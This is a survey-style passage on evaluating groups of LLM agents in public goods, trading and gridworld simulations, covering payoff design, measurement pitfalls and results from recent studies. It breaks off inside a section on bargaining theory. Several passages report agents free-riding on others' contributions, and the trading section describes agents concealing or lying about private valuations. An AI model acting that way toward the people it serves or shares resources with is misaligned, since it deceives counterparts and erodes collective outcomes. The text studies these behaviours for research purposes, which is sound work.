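# Evaluating societies of LLM agents in public goods, trading and gridworld environments

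## What is being evaluated and how a simulation is put together

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, reserve the word "agent" for systems that use such a model in a loop, where the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. The software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes into text the model can read.

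An LLM society is a group of LLM agents whose actions affect one another's results. Researchers put these groups into simulated environments with known rules and study the group's outcomes. They check whether the group pays for something all its members use, whether buyers and sellers complete the trades worth making, or whether agents on a map end up where the group needs them.

### Why the group needs its own test

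Suppose twenty AI assistants, each working for a different person, depend on one translation service. This example adapts one from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), with made-up numbers. The service can answer 100 requests a minute. Turning away extra requests takes up capacity, so each request above 100 lowers the number of answers by 0.5. The service divides its answers among the assistants in proportion to the requests each one sends. Each assistant sends either five or ten requests a minute.

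| Each of the other nineteen sends | Answers to an assistant that sends 5 | Answers to an assistant that sends 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An assistant gets more answers for its user by sending ten requests a minute, whatever the others do. If all twenty do this, the service receives 200 requests a minute and answers 50, so each user gets 2.5 answers a minute instead of the five they would get if every assistant held back. This is a social dilemma because each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if none cooperates than if all do.

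An assistant tested alone on the service sends ten requests, receives ten answers and outscores a more restrained rival. The test is sound, but making the assistant more skilled or more loyal to its user would not improve the group's result. Greater loyalty is, if anything, a reason to send ten requests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that aligning each agent with its own principal (the person or organisation it acts for) does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) finds the same gap between individual agents and the group even where a single organisation controls every agent: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

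An evaluator who knew how each assistant would respond to every possible history could calculate the collective result, but a test with a single agent never presents the histories that matter, which are the ones that other agents produce. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a test suite on this observation in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They give the example of a carmaker that cannot know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to work in both cases, so evaluators also have to ask "what if everyone behaved like that?"

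Groups can fail without any dilemma. Drivers who all want to avoid a crash will still crash if half keep left and half keep right, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. Cooperation can also be the failure, as when sellers jointly keep prices high at buyers' expense. So an evaluator has to define a good result before counting cooperative acts.

The translation service is invented, but its mechanism is real. Willis and colleagues point to web crawlers gathering training data for language models, whose combined traffic knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. No one had designed those crawlers as a group, and most societies of deployed agents may well arise the same way. In the industry consultations behind their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, though agents working for different people may still interact through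 shared documents, calendars and code.

### The parts of a run

A run is one complete play of an environment by one group, from a fresh start to the end. It usually consists of rounds, and in each round some or all of the agents act. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, give a formal list of what a simulator must specify. The centre of it is the rule by which an agent chooses:

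*action* ~ *P*( · | *observation*, *memory* ; *configuration* )

An agent's action is drawn at random from a distribution *P* that depends on what the agent observes this round, what it carries over from earlier rounds, and its configuration (its model version, prompt template and available tools). Because the configuration is part of the agent's decision rule, a researcher who rewords the prompt has, strictly speaking, changed the agent.

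The simulator also needs a scheduler (who acts when), a visibility rule (who sees what), payoffs (what each agent gains or loses) and a transition rule (how actions change the state of the world). In the translation case, one round could go as follows.

1. The program looks up the state. Last minute, eight assistants sent ten requests and twelve sent five, so the service received 140 and answered 80.
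2. It fills in a template for each assistant. An assistant that sent five reads that the service received 140 requests, that it got about three answers itself, and that it must now choose five or ten.
3. The model replies in ordinary text, perhaps with a paragraph of reasoning before the number.
4. A parser, a small piece of code, extracts the action from the reply.
5. When all twenty actions are in, the program computes the answers each assistant receives, updates the state and adds the round to the history.

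*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) sets out much the same sequence in pseudocode for a public goods game with three agents. Every step contains a decision that can affect the result. If a reply contains no usable number, the researcher can ask again, substitute a default or discard the run, and each choice yields different data. If the agents act in turn and see earlier messages, the last one faces a different problem from the first. Li and Tao therefore treat scheduling as part of the model.

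The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent remembers round three only if the program pastes it, or a summary of it, into the prompt for round four. The researcher therefore decides what the agent can remember. The software in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) makes this decision explicit. It adds each question and answer to the agent's memory by default, but a researcher can mark a question so that the exchange is not stored. An evaluator can then ask an agent mid-run what it expects the others to do without the question influencing later rounds.

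Many designs don't let agents communicate. The agents still interact if one agent's action changes another's payoff, as the assistants' requests do. Adding messages changes the problem because agents can then make promises and break them.

The payoffs described in the prompt may not match those computed by the code. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports such a mismatch in its own pilot. The prompt described a shared, regenerating stock from which groups of four agents drew, but the code granted every withdrawal in full, refilled the stock whenever it hit zero, and left the stock out of everyone's payoff. No agent could help or harm another, so the pilot contained no dilemma, as the paper acknowledges. A researcher can check for this problem with little effort by scripting the agents, changing one agent's action while holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether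 any other agent's payoff changes.

Some designs do not call the model in every round. Willis and colleagues ask each model once for a strategy in plain language, have the same model turn it into code, and run that code in the game. This makes it practical to simulate groups of hundreds and lets a developer read the strategy before using it. However, the model cannot react to events during the game, and the code responds only in ways the model wrote into it beforehand.

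### Conditions, seeds and who plays with whom

A condition is one combination of experimental settings, such as the model, prompt, rules and group size. Researchers repeat each condition over several runs, usually with a different seed for each run. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it fixes the chance elements that the program controls, such as the values that buyers and sellers draw. It may not fix the model's replies, because a model running on a company's servers can give different answers to the same prompt.

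Self-play means that a group consists of copies of one model. Each copy is a separate agent with its own history and random draws, so the copies can behave differently. Cross-play means that a group mixes different models. The term had a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used it for pairing agents trained separately by the same method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* (2026) describes the usual way to present the scores, a square table with the same agents along both sides. Self-play scores are on the diagonal and cross-play scores are in the other cells. A large gap between the two averages means that the agents rely on habits they formed with their training partners. The same table can be used for language models, with models in place of trained agents, as long as the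 groups are pairs.

### Three environments

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. The multiplier is greater than one but less than the number of members, so each unit contributed raises the group's total but returns less than one unit to the contributor. The instructions fit in a paragraph, which helps the game isolate whether agents will give up their own money to benefit the group, and whether they continue after seeing what others gave.

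In a bilateral trade, the buyer and seller each have a private reservation value. The buyer's is the most it would pay, say 80, and the seller's is the least it would accept, say 50. A sale at any price in between leaves both better off, with a total surplus of 30. Each side gets a better price by hiding its reservation value, but if both overdo it, the deal falls through and the surplus is lost, even though both sincerely want a deal. If the seller's value is above the buyer's, the right outcome is no sale. This environment isolates how agents handle private information, which Hammond and colleagues count among the main sources of failure between agents.

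A gridworld is a map of squares on which agents move, pick things up and get in each other's way, usually seeing only part of the map. Two well-known examples come from Melting Pot, a suite by Leibo and colleagues. In Clean Up, players earn reward by picking berries, but berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and whoever cleans it earns nothing while doing so. In Commons Harvest, a patch of apples never grows back once someone has taken the last one. Leibo and colleagues designed these games for reinforcement learning agents, so a language model needs the map converted into text or an image. Gridworlds show how agents coordinate in space and time, including who goes where, who does which job and who gives way. They don't isolate coordination from navigation, because an agent that means to clean the river also has to find it.

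### Two purposes that need different evidence

Some researchers run these environments to learn about AI agents that companies will deploy. Others use the agents as stand-ins for people, hoping to study a market or a policy without recruiting human participants. Liu and colleagues separate the two uses, which matters because the same run can be good evidence for one purpose and nearly worthless for the other.

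If the concern is deployment, the agents themselves are the subject of the evaluation, so they don't need to resemble people. The evaluator has to show that the tested agents match the ones that will be deployed in model version, instructions, tools and memory, and that the environment reproduces the incentives they will face. If all twenty assistants had limited themselves to five requests, that would be good news about those assistants, regardless of how humans would behave in their place.

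If a simulation is meant to support claims about people, its agents must behave like people, and checking this requires human data. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) makes such a comparison. Its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma (each player chooses to cooperate or defect) on the same networks that human participants occupied in an earlier experiment, so every simulated pattern can be compared with a human one. A lifelike transcript is a poor substitute for this comparison because, as Li and Tao argue, an agent can sound exactly like a voter or a patient and still follow the wrong decision process. The error will show only when the incentives change.

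Downes and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that cooperation is a problem only for parties who stand to win or lose by it, and that a model trained to predict text has nothing to lose. Li and Tao attribute much of the trouble to the environments, which tend to leave out the institutions and information flows that shape real behaviour. In principle, better environments should close the gap if Li and Tao are right, but not if Downes and colleagues are. Deployed agents need testing in either case, because an assistant with nothing at stake can still use up a shared quota.

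### What evaluators disagree about

The oldest disagreement is over how complex the test environment should be. Willis and colleagues favour simple games, because these separate strategic reasoning from the ability to operate in a complicated world and let a researcher examine an agent's responses exhaustively. In *MultiAgentBench*, by contrast, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025) have agents write research proposals, build in Minecraft, repair databases, bargain and play the deception game Werewolf. In a simple game based on the translation service, each assistant would read in one sentence that the service is overloaded and that others share it. A real assistant would have to work that out from slow replies. Good behaviour in the game therefore shows what an agent does once someone has explained the dilemma to it, which is useful but less than a deployer needs to know.

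The choice of measure is also open. In a game with payoffs, the group's total payoff is an obvious candidate, but it doesn't show how much each agent received. Zhu and colleagues also have another language model score planning and communication on a five-point scale. These scores may capture teamwork that the total misses, or they may reward agents for sounding cooperative.

If twenty assistants each make one choice a minute for fifty minutes, the run produces a thousand choices. These choices are not independent, because every choice after the first minute responds to the same shared traffic. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the whole run as the unit of analysis, so the thousand choices count as one observation.

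Ye and colleagues are also the strictest about what can be concluded from a result. They want researchers to vary the wording, memory format, model and rules to see whether the finding holds, and to claim no more than those checks support. They ask for a little checking when a simulation only suggests a hypothesis, more when it explains why a group behaves as it does, and the most when it recommends a policy. These checks require many more runs.

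## The case for public goods games with stated payoffs

An evaluator who needs many runs has good reason to start with a public goods game, because each decision takes one short prompt and one number in reply. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on six small economic games, including a public goods game. Running all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, while a single run of a more realistic task, in which teams of agents analysed data and wrote a scientific report, took 10.4 minutes.

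The stated payoffs matter more than the speed because they let the evaluator work out, before the first run, the best total the group could reach and the choice that would earn each agent the most. Each agent chooses one number, and the evaluator can compute how every possible choice affects that agent's payoff and everyone else's. When a team of agents does badly at building in Minecraft, the cause could be poor planning, a misread map or an unwillingness to share, and no formula gives the best achievable score. Economists have also run public goods games with people for some forty years, so evaluators can compare the agents with human groups.

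### The payoff

Write *N* for the number of agents, *e* for the endowment (the money each agent receives for the round), *c* for one agent's contribution, *C* for the total of all contributions and *r* for the multiplier. That agent's payoff for the round is

*payoff* = *e* − *c* + (*r* / *N*) × *C*

An agent that contributes one unit gets back *r*/*N*, the marginal per-capita return, so it loses by contributing whenever *r* is smaller than *N*, whatever the others do. The group's total payoff is *N* × *e* + (*r* − 1) × *C*, which rises with every contribution as long as *r* is greater than 1. The game is therefore a dilemma only when *r* is between 1 and *N*. If *r* is below 1, contributions reduce the group's total payoff, and if *r* is above *N*, a selfish agent contributes everything, so its interest no longer conflicts with the group's.

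With four agents, an endowment of 20 and a multiplier of 1.6, an agent gets back 0.4 of each unit it gives. If each agent gives everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

| Agents contributing 20 | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Any contributor in this table gains 12 by stopping (from 32 to 44, say, or from 24 to 36), but if all four stop, they each get 20 instead of 32. Three contributors and one free-rider all earn more than they would if nobody gave, but if only two players contribute, those two earn less.

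### What people do

People contribute more than the selfish choice but less than the group's best choice. A standard experiment with human players, from Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), uses the same numbers as the table: four players who stay together for ten rounds, 20 tokens a round and a return of 0.4. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that players usually start by giving about half their endowment and then drift slowly towards zero without reaching it. A meta-analysis of many such experiments, which Affonso (2026) uses as a benchmark in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found an average contribution of 37.7% of the endowment.

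The other classic finding is that people will pay to punish other players, and contributions go up when they do. In Fehr and Gächter's version, which *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adapts for LLM agents, players see what everyone gave and can then pay to reduce someone else's earnings. This creates a second dilemma, because the punisher bears the cost while the whole group benefits from better behaviour, so a selfish player would leave the punishing to others.

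Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose in every round between a group with sanctions and a group without. Participants moved towards the sanctioning group even when they had at first preferred the other, and by the final periods 92.9% were in it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the human average contribution as 18.3 tokens out of 20.

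### Group size changes the incentive

A multiplier of 1.6 is common, and researchers tend to reuse it across designs. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) uses it in a two-player game, where each token contributed returns 0.8 to the contributor, and *M3-BENCH* (2026) uses it in a five-player task, where the return is 0.32. A player therefore loses 0.2 per token contributed in the first game and 0.68 in the second, which makes them very different tests of generosity.

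The problem is worse in larger groups. With a multiplier of 2, a contributor gets back 0.5 per unit contributed among four agents and about 0.03 among 64. If contributions fall as a researcher scales up from four agents to 64, or to the hundreds that Willis and colleagues simulate, the cause may be the larger group or the net cost of contributing, which has almost doubled. Raising the multiplier along with the group keeps the return constant, as in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), where ten agents and a multiplier of 5 give 0.5. But returning 0.5 among 64 agents takes a multiplier of 32, so full contribution multiplies everyone's money by 32 instead of 2. No setting holds both the private cost and the collective benefit fixed while the group grows. The researcher therefore has to vary group size and incentive separately, with some comparisons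 at a constant *r* and others at a constant *r*/*N*.

The same ambiguity appears when group size is fixed and only the multiplier changes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* varies the multiplier in a three-player extension of FAIRGAME, a software framework for running language models through economic games. In each of ten rounds, every agent either contributes 10 or keeps it, and the agents know when the game will end. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, playing in English and Vietnamese.

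| Multiplier | Return per unit | Net cost to an agent of contributing 10 | Gain to each agent if all three contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.37 | 6.33 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 19 |

Cooperation rose with the multiplier for all three models in both languages, through most of the game. This is good evidence that the agents respond to the payoffs, but it can't show which payoff they respond to, because raising the multiplier both lowers the private cost of contributing and increases the group's gain. A few runs with six players and a multiplier of 4 would help separate the two. The return to a player on each unit contributed would stay at 0.67, as with three players and a multiplier of 2, while each player's gain from full contribution would triple.

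Cooperation also fell over the ten rounds, from a start of roughly 40–60%, and it fell faster and further in Vietnamese. By the end, all three agents in a group usually kept the money. This looks like the decline in human groups, but the researchers influenced the result more by telling agents to be cooperative or selfish. Under the selfish instruction, contribution rates were about 2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1% for Mistral Large and zero for GPT-4o. The plan was ten runs per condition, but the reported averages are based on ten for Mistral Large, eight for Claude 3.5 Haiku and six for GPT-4o.

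### Wealth that carries over

In the basic game, agents receive a new endowment each round. Some designs let agents keep their winnings and stake them again, which seems more realistic but makes the results much harder to interpret. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran such a game in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, with ten agents, ten rounds, a starting wealth of 10 and a multiplier of 3.

If all ten agents contribute everything, their wealth triples each round and grows by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 over ten rounds. If they all contribute half, it doubles each round and grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. So a group that is half as cooperative finishes with less than 2% as much money. An average of final payoffs over several runs would mostly reflect the most cooperative run.

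Rounds also get unequal weight. In the fully cooperative group, round ten accounts for two thirds of all tokens contributed, and the last three rounds account for 96%. An average of tokens contributed would therefore reflect almost nothing about how the group began. Hu and colleagues largely avoid this by analysing the share of wealth that each agent contributes, which is comparable across rounds. But the agents still face stakes that may be thousands of times larger at the end than at the start, and a change in behaviour over time could be a response to the rising stakes. Giving agents a fresh endowment each round removes this problem.

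### Other choices that change the game

A yes-or-no contribution is easy to parse and gives a simple cooperation rate, but a graded one shows more. In the data of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, two of OpenAI's reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) have almost the same average contribution, 9.2 tokens out of 20 for o1-preview and 9.3 for o3-mini at its low setting. The o1-preview agents were split between giving (15 or more tokens 44% of the time) and free-riding (5 or fewer 51% of the time), while the o3-mini agents usually gave amounts in between, never 15 or more and rarely 5 or fewer. An evaluator can see this difference only with graded contributions and the full distribution.

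If players know which round is last, the theory predicts that selfish agents never cooperate. A selfish agent keeps everything in the final round because no later round can reward or punish it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so it earns nothing either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. In Affonso's repeated games, models differed sharply in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten.

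When the ending is uncertain, the argument fails, and contributing can be in an agent's own interest. If each agent in the four-player example contributes until somebody defects and then stops for good, a defector gains 12 in the current round (44 instead of 32) but loses 12 in each later round (20 instead of 32). The expected loss is larger than the gain if the chance of another round is above one half. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), agents know that another round is 99% likely, so even entirely selfish agents could sustain cooperation. High contributions in such a game are therefore evidence that the group can keep a bargain going, but not that its members would give anything up.

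Contributions also depend on what agents see of one another. Hu and colleagues found that contributions held up better over the rounds in groups that saw every member's contribution than in groups that saw only the average. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, individual contributions are visible, but the agents' identifying numbers change every round. An agent can punish a free-rider in that round but can't recognise it later, so no agent acquires a reputation.

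The wording of the prompt may also affect contributions. The FAIRGAME extension gives agents worked payoff examples, which should reduce arithmetic errors, but an example in which everyone contributes also draws attention to that outcome. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* goes further, with a statement that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high and a request to consider how this round's choice affects later ones. An agent that then gives generously may be responding to these cues. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left any goal or norm out of their prompt.

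Asking agents questions can change their behavior. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) asked agents privately after each round what others typically contribute and what one ought to contribute, then included the answers in later prompts. This raised average contributions in all four models tested, by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens out of 10. Keeping the questions and answers out of the agents' memory, as Liu and colleagues' software allows, avoids this effect.

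Finally, an experiment cannot show that an intervention helps if agents already give everything at baseline, so *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* includes only models whose baseline results could go either way.

### Punishment, reward and the choice of institution

Adding a punishment stage can turn a failing group into a successful one without changing the model. *Avalon-M1* (2026) follows the small version of one model through training on collective rewards. Without punishment, the model's average contribution peaked at 81% of the endowment at training step 100, dropped to 31% at step 150 and then partly recovered. With punishment, it stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. A developer who tested only the game with punishment would have missed the collapse.

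Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made the punishment stage optional, following Gürerk's experiment. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joins either a sanctioning or a sanction-free institution, then decides how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplies contributions by 1.6 and shares them out within each institution. Members of the sanctioning institution can then spend up to 20 further tokens on each other, and each token either adds 1 to another member's payoff or subtracts 3. An agent earns 52 a round if everyone contributes fully and nobody sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributes or sanctions.

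| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning institution | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
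| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

The other rows average five runs. Repetition is cheap only if the model is: a run cost $0.19 with GPT-4o-mini and $55.49 with o1-preview.

Each of the four conventional models contributed more than any of the five reasoning configurations, which is the basis for the paper's title. o1-mini mostly stayed out of the sanctioning institution and then let its contributions fall towards zero. In its written justifications, it often cited free-riding or the game's equilibrium. The conventional models resembled people in how much they contributed but not in how they enforced contributions. Humans gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments.

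Once agents can punish each other, the contribution rate no longer measures how well the group did. GPT-4o contributed five tokens less than Llama and earned more. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. By the paper's formulas, Llama's contributions should have earned each agent about 51 tokens a round. Each earned about four fewer, presumably because of punishment. The o3-mini agents at the high setting contributed 12.6 and still finished below 40, worse off than if all seven had done nothing.

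There are also reasons to doubt that reasoning caused the free-riding. o3-mini contributed more with each increase in reasoning effort. All five reasoning configurations came from OpenAI, and Affonso later found that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its reasoning capability does. In the larger comparison by Kumar and colleagues, reasoning variants were on average no further from the group's best outcome than other models, though the margin of error allows a moderate difference in either direction. *Corrupted by Reasoning* therefore establishes that some reasoning models of early 2025 free-rode heavily in this game, but not that reasoning generally makes models less cooperative.

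The fixed multiplier is a problem here too, because agents choose how large their group is. A token returns 0.23 to its giver if all seven agents share an institution and 0.8 if only two do. By the stated formula, an agent alone in an institution gets 1.6 back for each token and faces no dilemma. Two models whose agents split differently between the institutions therefore face different incentives.

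### Whether cooperation survives a move

Hu and colleagues tried a different way to raise contributions, planting "anchoring agents" that always give everything. Each group of ten contained none, one or two of them. They crossed this with three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3), public or anonymous contributions, and a known or unknown ending, for 36 conditions. They ran each condition three times, for a total of 108 sessions.

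Without anchors, the share of wealth contributed typically started near 55% and fell by about three percentage points a round. With one anchor the share barely fell, and with two it rose slightly. These figures exclude the anchors' own contributions, so the other agents gave more than they would have without anchors.

In round 11 each agent moved to a single game with nine strangers, no anchors and no history, keeping only a summary of its beliefs that it had written earlier. The number of anchors it had played with before no longer made a significant difference, except that GPT-4.1 kept some of its extra cooperation after ten rounds with two anchors and public contributions. The model mattered much more. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 tokens out of 10, Gemini gave considerably more and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

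Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without internalising a norm. The practical lesson for developers is sound enough, that a few generous bots may sustain a group's contributions only while they are in it. The claim about internalisation is less secure, because a model keeps nothing between calls. Only the summary could carry a norm into round 11, and a different summary might have carried more. With three runs per condition, the study could also have missed a modest effect, especially as the researchers set the models' randomness to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike.

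Hu and colleagues also found that agents in groups with anchors gave less relative to what they expected from others, which they interpret as free-riding on the anchors' generosity. This result is partly arithmetic, because two agents that give everything raise the average contribution of an agent's nine companions from 50% to 61% even if the other seven still give half. An agent that notices this and keeps giving half will look more selfish, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

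### Does the agent recite a known game?

A drawback of the long human record is that language models have very probably read it, along with the textbook analysis. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues even begin their prompts by telling the agent that it is in a public goods game. A model could recall that free-riding is the rational answer, or that decent people contribute, and give little weight to the numbers in the prompt.

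Teo has the most direct evidence for this. He ran 360 combinations of settings with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using Herrmann's rules. Human contributions decline over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models cooperated more when told that the game had no fixed end, yet they didn't defect when the prompt marked a round as the last. Teo concludes that they retrieve an answer for the type of game and stick to it. Llama-3.3-70B also fits this description. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiments, it contributed between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5, although the figures for 1.2 and 2.5 come from one run each.

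Matching the human data wouldn't settle the question either, because a model that had memorised the data would match it too. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem. The agents reproduced known human results and also behaved as expected when the researchers combined treatments that no earlier study had combined. But the results for those combinations can only be compared with expectations, not with human data.

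Defenders of small games can point out that the rules are easy to change. Qwen 2.5 is an old and small family, and Gemini 3 Pro did notice the last round in Affonso's games, although defecting in the last round is also textbook advice. A cleaner check is to change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. With four agents and a multiplier of 5, each token contributed returns 1.25 tokens to the giver, so an agent that keeps its tokens and explains that free-riding is rational is repeating the textbook answer instead of using the stated payoffs.

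They can also argue that recitation doesn't matter if it predicts what agents do elsewhere. An assistant that recites the case for free-riding may also free-ride on a shared quota. Kumar and colleagues tested this by giving their 41 models the report-writing task, with all teams sharing one budget. Behaviour in the games predicted the accuracy, quality and completeness of the reports, even after adjustment for model size and benchmark scores. The clearest predictor was a game in which agents draw on a common pool to improve their own part of a joint product. Models that drew more in that game wrote worse reports on all three measures.

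So far, the public goods game provides weaker evidence than the other games that small games predict teamwork. With scores on the other games held constant, models that contributed more wrote reports that scored higher on quality but lower on accuracy and completeness. Each model has only one score per game, so the 3,473 conditions in the analysis contain just 41 independent values of the public goods score. Kumar and colleagues claim only an association.

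## The case for bilateral trading with private information

In a bilateral trade, each side has a private reservation value (the buyer's highest price or the seller's lowest) and has to decide how much to reveal about it. An evaluator can therefore observe how agents ask, hint, conceal and lie in a setting where both could benefit. The choice between contributing and keeping in a public goods game doesn't test these behaviors. When the payoffs are stated, everyone also knows what a contribution is worth to everyone else, so an agent can mislead the others only about its intentions.

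Conversation also affects trading outcomes. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had pairs of agents swap two kinds of goods. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only their own valuations, extending the conversation from two to twelve messages raised their joint gains, as a share of the maximum, by 30.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when they knew each other's valuations from the start. The comparison covers only six markets, and the agents may have learned as much from rejected offers as from words. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested the effect of words more directly by removing the messages and leaving only numerical offers. In self-play, GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

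People have also started to delegate this kind of bargaining to AI agents. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment that Erdogan and colleagues describe, about seventy people let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. A buyer in such a market needs to tell their agent the most they would pay, say $1,000, but needs that limit to stay hidden from the seller's agent.

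### Setting up a negotiation

The evaluator first draws a value for the buyer and a cost for the seller. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, base the draws on 2,332 real product listings. For a product that has sold for between $100 and $200, the seller's cost ranges from $60 to $90 and the buyer's value from $40 to $210. In some pairs the buyer's value is therefore below the seller's cost, and no trade is worthwhile.

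If every pair can trade profitably, an agent that says yes to everything looks perfect. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) draws the seller's cost and the buyer's value from ranges that never overlap. For a kilogram of rice, the cost is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the value between $2.10 and $3.00. The agents closed between 97.5% and 100% of deals in every condition, but this rate can't distinguish good judgement from eagerness to deal. Erdogan and colleagues also keep only the profitable pairs in their single-item bargaining, but tell the agents that value and cost are independent draws between 20 and 100. If that were true, a deal would be possible only half the time, so an agent that believes the prompt will be too pessimistic about reaching one.

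The designer must next decide what each side knows. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare four conditions: both sides know both numbers, only the seller knows both, only the buyer knows both, or each side knows its own number and the range of the other's. Erdogan and colleagues instead vary how much each agent learns. At the lowest level an agent knows only its own number, at the middle level it also learns whether a profitable price exists, and at full disclosure it learns the other side's exact number. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiation, only the buyer has private information, which is whether demand for the product is high or low. The two sides bargain over a quantity and a total payment.

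The evaluator then has to distinguish commitments from talk. "Would you consider 60?" may be an offer or a question, and the evaluator can't compute payoffs without knowing which. Bergemann and colleagues give agents separate commands for making a binding offer, accepting, rejecting, quitting and sending a message. The seller posts a price, the buyer responds, and they alternate for up to ten rounds. In the design of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, both sides submit an offer and a message at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint as soon as the bid reaches the ask. Liang and Xu use a second language model to extract the final terms from the conversation. They repeated the extraction on 300 negotiations with a model from another company, and the results differed on one payment.

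A deadline matters because it determines who makes the last offer. Erdogan and colleagues allow two, four or six messages, and the agent sending the final one can only accept or reject. With two messages, the first agent names a price and the second accepts or rejects it.

Delay can also reduce profit. Liang and Xu multiply each side's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first, so with a factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 agreed in round three is worth 81. A round between language models takes seconds, and no real company loses a tenth of its profit in that time, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted results as a stress test.

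### What strategic agents can achieve

An evaluator might expect good negotiators to complete every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that this is generally impossible. Suppose a buyer and a seller, both indifferent to risk, bargain over one item. Their values are independent draws from continuous distributions that both sides know, with every value in each range possible. The ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No procedure then has all four of these properties:

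- each side does best by acting on its true value;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider puts in money;
- the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller.

The theorem still applies when agents can talk freely. If strategic agents can achieve an outcome in equilibrium (where neither gains by changing its own strategy) by talking and haggling, they could also achieve it by reporting their values truthfully to a suitable mediator. The theorem rules out full efficiency for every mediator.

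Chatterjee and Samuelson's double auction, also from 1983, shows how much strategic agents lose. The buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Both sides submit a price at the same time, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium both prices are linear:

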